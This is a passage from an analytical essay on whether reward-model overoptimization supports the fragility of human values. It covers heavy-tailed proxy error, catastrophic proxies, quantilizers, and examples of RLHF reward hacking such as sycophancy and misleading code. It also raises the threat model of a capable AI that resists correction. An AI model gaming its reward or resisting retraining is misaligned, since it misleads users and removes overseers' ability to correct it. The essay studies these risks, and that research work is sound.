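| Claim | What it means | Carlsmith's view |
|---|---|---|
| Value fragility | A future optimized very hard for one agent's values is worth little to an agent with slightly different values | False for some pairs of values; otherwise needs more study |
| Non-convergent reflection | Agents who start with slightly different attitudes would still differ after ideal reflection | Probably false |
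| Real-world divergence | Both of the above, so another person's ideal future would be worth little to you | Doubtful, since other people's ideal futures might well be great |
| Extreme optimization | Advanced agents will in fact optimize that hard | Open |

Experiments on reward models are relevant to the first claim. They hold the objective fixed and increase the optimization, so they don't test what anyone would value after reflection or whether future systems will optimize an objective to the extreme.

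Carlsmith gives some cases where value fragility fails. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a universe run by an agent that wants as many as possible. Fragility can also fail if one agent gives some weight to the other's values. Carlsmith also considers an AI closer to chatbots, which tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly distorted ideas of all three. He finds it unclear how much optimization it would take before this AI behaved radically differently from one with the right ideas.

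The number of optimizers may also matter. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a page of comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader agrees that relentless optimization of an imprecise goal would probably make the universe dull, but only if a single system had a lasting, overwhelming advantage over everything else. Carlsmith notes that many people intuitively expect several competing agents to be safer, but has not found a strong explanation of why.

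### Two readings of the same experiments

Someone who thinks slightly wrong values are tolerable can draw on the experiments for a gentle reading:

- Moderate optimization makes answers better.
- Better reward models delay the fall in quality.
- Bad answers look bad.
- Developers can correct what looks bad.

Someone who thinks slightly wrong values are ruinous can draw on them too, for a fragile reading:

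- The curves fitted to gold reward have no floor.
- Text from heavily optimized policies stays on topic but loses most of what made it good.
- The failures that survive training are the ones that evaluators miss.

Some kinds of reward model error can't make answers worse than they were before optimization, so it helps to work out how far quality should fall in theory before testing these claims.

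### Why unrelated errors have a floor

An answer's proxy score x is the sum of its true value v and the reward model's error e. Both v and e average zero under the starting policy. If they are independent and standard normal, this is regressional Goodhart, and an answer's expected true value is half its score. The highest-scoring of 1,000 answers then has an expected score of about 4.6 and an expected true value of about 2.3.

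If the errors are instead heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution, an extremely high score nearly always comes from a huge error. The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed example.

| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
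|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 0.04 |

For high scores, the last column is close to 4/x. True value rises, peaks and falls, much as gold reward does in the experiments, but it falls only towards zero, the starting average. If the errors are independent of value, selecting for high scores can't push the average below zero, because for any given error a better answer gets a higher score.

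Kwa and colleagues (2024) studied heavy-tailed error in RLHF with a KL penalty. A rough calculation shows why the penalty may not help. Suppose that one answer in s³ scores about s, and a policy replaces a share 1/√s of its ordinary answers with answers like these. Its average proxy score rises by about √s, while its KL divergence is at most

3 log(s)/√s

With s = 10,000, the policy changes 1% of its answers and gains 100 points, with a divergence of at most 0.28 nats. With s = 1,000,000, it changes 0.1% and gains 1,000 points, with a divergence of at most 0.04 nats. The score can grow without limit while the divergence approaches zero and true value hardly changes. This doesn't happen when errors are normally distributed, because high scores become rare much faster.

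Whether falling back to the average is harmless or disastrous depends on what is being averaged. In best-of-n sampling, the average is an ordinary answer from the starting policy, which may be quite useful. Carlsmith describes the equivalent for a superintelligence that searches an enormous range of possible worlds. If its slightly wrong goal stops tracking ours at the extreme, we should expect the result to be about as valuable as a random arrangement of matter. Most people would see almost no value in that, though someone who cares only about preventing suffering might be content with it.

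### How quality can fall below the start

Some real policies ended up worse than they started. In the legal experiment in *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell 43 percentage points below its starting level. Selecting for high reward can't explain this drop if the reward model's errors are independent of an answer's true value. Unstable training might explain it, because it can damage a model regardless of the reward. Otherwise, the reward model must tend to overrate worse answers.

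If v and e are jointly normal, the expected true value at score x is

x · (Var(v) + Cov(v, e)) / Var(x)

This is negative for positive scores only if the covariance is below −Var(v), in which case quality declines from the first step of optimization. For quality to rise and then fall, the relation between score and value has to change during optimization.

A shared resource can produce this change. In a 2020 model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, human value consists of several attributes, and the proxy leaves some of them out. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the model's result as conditions under which every proxy that lacks one attribute is catastrophic.

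In this example, an answer can have at most ten sentences, and a rubric rewards details but ignores warnings. The original answer has two sentences of details (a = 2) and two of warnings (b = 2). Training raises a, first by filling the space for six more sentences and then by replacing warnings with details. The table shows how the answer's true value changes, measured as √(ab) if an answer needs both and as √a + √b if one can partly make up for the other.

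| Details | Warnings | Value if both are needed | Value if one can replace the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.00 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.16 |

Quality rises until the space runs out and then falls. The final answer is worthless if it needs both details and warnings, but still better than the original if details can partly replace warnings. The damage therefore depends on how the parts of value combine as well as on what the proxy omits. Yudkowsky's claim that one loss can ruin the future assumes that some parts of human value are irreplaceable, like the warnings in the third column.

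Cross and colleagues also cite Neth (2026), who criticizes the 2020 model by arguing that a proxy could cover every attribute and still be too simple. Their own paper looks for catastrophic proxies of this and other kinds. In their simplest model, a proxy passes training if it gives the wrong value to at most a set share of possible states. They call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it without limit drives human value to its lowest level, whatever the starting point and optimization method. If people regard no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy exists once training allows even one state to have the wrong value. If people regard k states as perfect and assign at least three different values overall, a catastrophic proxy exists once training allows k + 1 such errors.

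One example is a railway junction with two trains and four switch settings, each leading to a different outcome. People value three of the outcomes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. A proxy that gets the first three right but values the crash at 1 is wrong about only one outcome in four, yet optimizing it causes the crash.

The theorem proves that such a proxy can exist but not that training is likely to produce it. Suppose that the proxy gives one of the four states, chosen at random, a random value between 0 and 1. The agent then chooses the crash only 2.5% of the time, and the average outcome is worth 0.825, compared with 0.9 for a perfect proxy. Random errors do more damage in larger worlds. Suppose there are 100,000 states with true values spread evenly between 0 and 0.9, and the proxy has random errors in 1% of them. The top-rated state is then almost certainly one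 of those with an error, and its expected true value is 0.45, the average for all states. Only errors that favour the worst states lead to catastrophe.

### Testing the gentle reading

The evidence that moderate optimization helps is very strong, since raters preferred a small model trained with RLHF to one over a hundred times its size. Quality can still fall from the start if the proxy's errors are in the wrong places. The larger difficulty for the case against fragility is that people who think human values are fragile can accept that moderate optimization helps. They expect a slightly wrong objective to agree with the right one when the search is limited, and to diverge from it only under extreme optimization.

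So the argument depends on whether optimization stays moderate. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that limiting an AI's capabilities by the right amount averts catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes. Cross and colleagues point to quantilizers, a design proposed by Taylor in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the top share q of its options instead of taking the best one. This makes any option at most 1/q times as likely to be chosen as it would be if the quantilizer picked at random from all its options. If one option in a million is disastrous and q is 1%, the risk of disaster is at most one in 10,000.

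Grace thinks developers have some reason to accept such limits, because a system that optimizes too hard for a badly specified goal also serves its own users badly. But some of the harm falls on other people, so Grace expects developers to choose more powerful optimizers than would be best for society.

Better reward models delay the fall in true reward, but the delay is worth less if someone keeps optimizing. Guaranteeing a good result requires a stronger kind of accuracy. If the proxy's evaluation of every possible policy is within ε of the true one, the policy it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the proxy can overrate the former by at most ε and underrate the latter by at most ε. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an error can be small on tested examples and much larger for the policies that optimization reaches. Developers can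 directly measure only the error on tested examples.

Progress may also be slow. If the peak gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues propose, doubling the gain requires raising M to the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. A developer who increases the permitted KL divergence only as fast as log M still gets a higher peak and a later fall, as in the gentle reading.

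The claim that bad answers look bad holds best under extreme optimization, which produces obvious nonsense such as "thoghtwise". It is weaker under moderate optimization, where an answer may contain an invented statistic or a flattering judgement. In a study by Wen and colleagues, programmers accepted a larger share of the wrong programs after RLHF, even though they could run the code. The claim therefore fails for some of the errors that matter most, though better evaluation can catch many of them.

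Correcting these problems has mostly worked so far. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and Marklund and colleagues note that most known reward hacking is benign and that changing the objective usually fixes it. Some corrections were slower or only partial. OpenAI found the source of the goblins after GPT-5.5 had already started training, and when researchers corrected for length in DPO, quality still rose and then fell.

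The premise also depends on people remaining able to correct the system. Marklund and colleagues warn about a capable AI that pursues a fixed objective, and Yudkowsky warns about a mind that controls the future, with nobody left to restore a lost value. A chatbot that overuses "goblin" can't prevent its developer from retraining it, so the ease of correcting chatbots is little evidence of how easily people could correct a system that might resist.

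### Testing the fragile reading

The fitted curves have no floor, but this comes from the formulas and was never observed. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, the values used earlier for illustration, the best-of-n formula gives a gold reward of −14 standard deviations at a KL divergence of 100 nats. That would take about 7 × 10⁴³ samples, and Gao and colleagues stopped at 60,000, or about 10 nats. There is a limit to how bad an answer can be, so a curve that describes real quality must level off somewhere. In some experiments with a KL penalty, gold reward levelled off near its peak.

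Heavily optimized text better supports the view that human values are fragile. The overoptimized Reddit summaries still mentioned the landlord and the fridge but lost their grammar, their tone and sometimes the facts. The wedding stories reportedly stayed cheerful but lost their subject. In both cases, the text kept what the reward covered and lost much of the rest, as we would expect if a proxy omits part of what people value.

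These policies also lack something like boredom, because their reward gives no credit for variety. All eight summaries followed one template, which closely resembles Yudkowsky's example of a mind replaying a single experience. The loss was much smaller than in his example, though. Most of the summaries still conveyed at least the gist, and a reader with no other source would probably prefer the one about the fridge to nothing. The samples show how optimizing for a reward can lose values that the reward omits, but they are far from showing that nearly everything of worth disappears.

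The claim about surviving failures partly reflects selection, which leaves mostly unnoticed errors even in a policy that has become more accurate. The remaining errors are hard to find, but not necessarily numerous or serious. The claim is evidence that human values are fragile only where hidden errors also become more common or more harmful, as they may have in the programming experiment.

### From reward curves to values

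Even a perfectly measured curve would be weak evidence about how much value survives, because gold reward has an arbitrary zero and unit. We can't tell from a fall in gold reward from 0.5 to −0.5 what share of an answer's worth has been lost, just as we can't tell from a fall in temperature from 10°C to −10°C what share of the heat has been lost. This weakens the claim that optimization destroys nearly all value as much as the claim that it destroys only a little.

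Theorists avoid the problem by defining what values on their scale mean. Cross and colleagues let 0 stand for the worst imaginable outcome and 1 for the best. Marklund and colleagues compare an AI's results with two baselines. The first is the best result from a policy chosen with no information about its surroundings or anyone's wishes, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The second is the result from an AI that understands its surroundings perfectly but maximizes a goal unrelated to ours. They count a result as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these baselines. For a chatbot, a baseline like the first might be a blank reply. A clumsy summary is probably better than a blank reply, but a wrong drug dose is worse.

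The gold standard may also share the proxy's errors. If both overrate confident prose, gold reward stays high while real quality falls, so it understates the damage. Shared errors cast doubt on both the fragile reading's evidence of how much is lost and the gentle reading's evidence that better reward models help. A gold model can also exaggerate the damage, for example by giving low scores to an unusual style that readers wouldn't mind.

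The harm is also limited because a chatbot only produces text. A reader can ignore a useless answer, so even a terrible policy changes little unless someone acts on what it wrote. Marklund and colleagues describe a system without this protection, a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the grid runs as it does now. Even random changes would probably do little damage, because people would reject most of them. A highly competent agent with a flawed measure of success could do much more damage. The mildness and ugliness of bad chatbot answers are therefore both weak evidence about whether slightly wrong values would be safe or ruinous in such a system.

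Most of the policies in these experiments were also far weaker than current systems. A stronger policy might understand what its developers meant and write better answers for the same reward, or it might find exploits that a weak one misses.

Finally, a reward model differs from the values of the policy it trains. The policy may learn a set of habits without pursuing reward, or anything else, as a goal. Grace suggests that many useful systems could work this way, more like a large collection of reflexes than a maximizer. Marklund and colleagues analyse agents that choose actions for their outcomes. Their analysis includes goals learned through RLHF, but it fits an agent scored on a long series of events better than a chatbot scored on one reply. A policy that ends every summary with "pls halp" has probably learned a habit, which is weak evidence about whether a system with goals of its own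 would produce tolerable or ruinous results.
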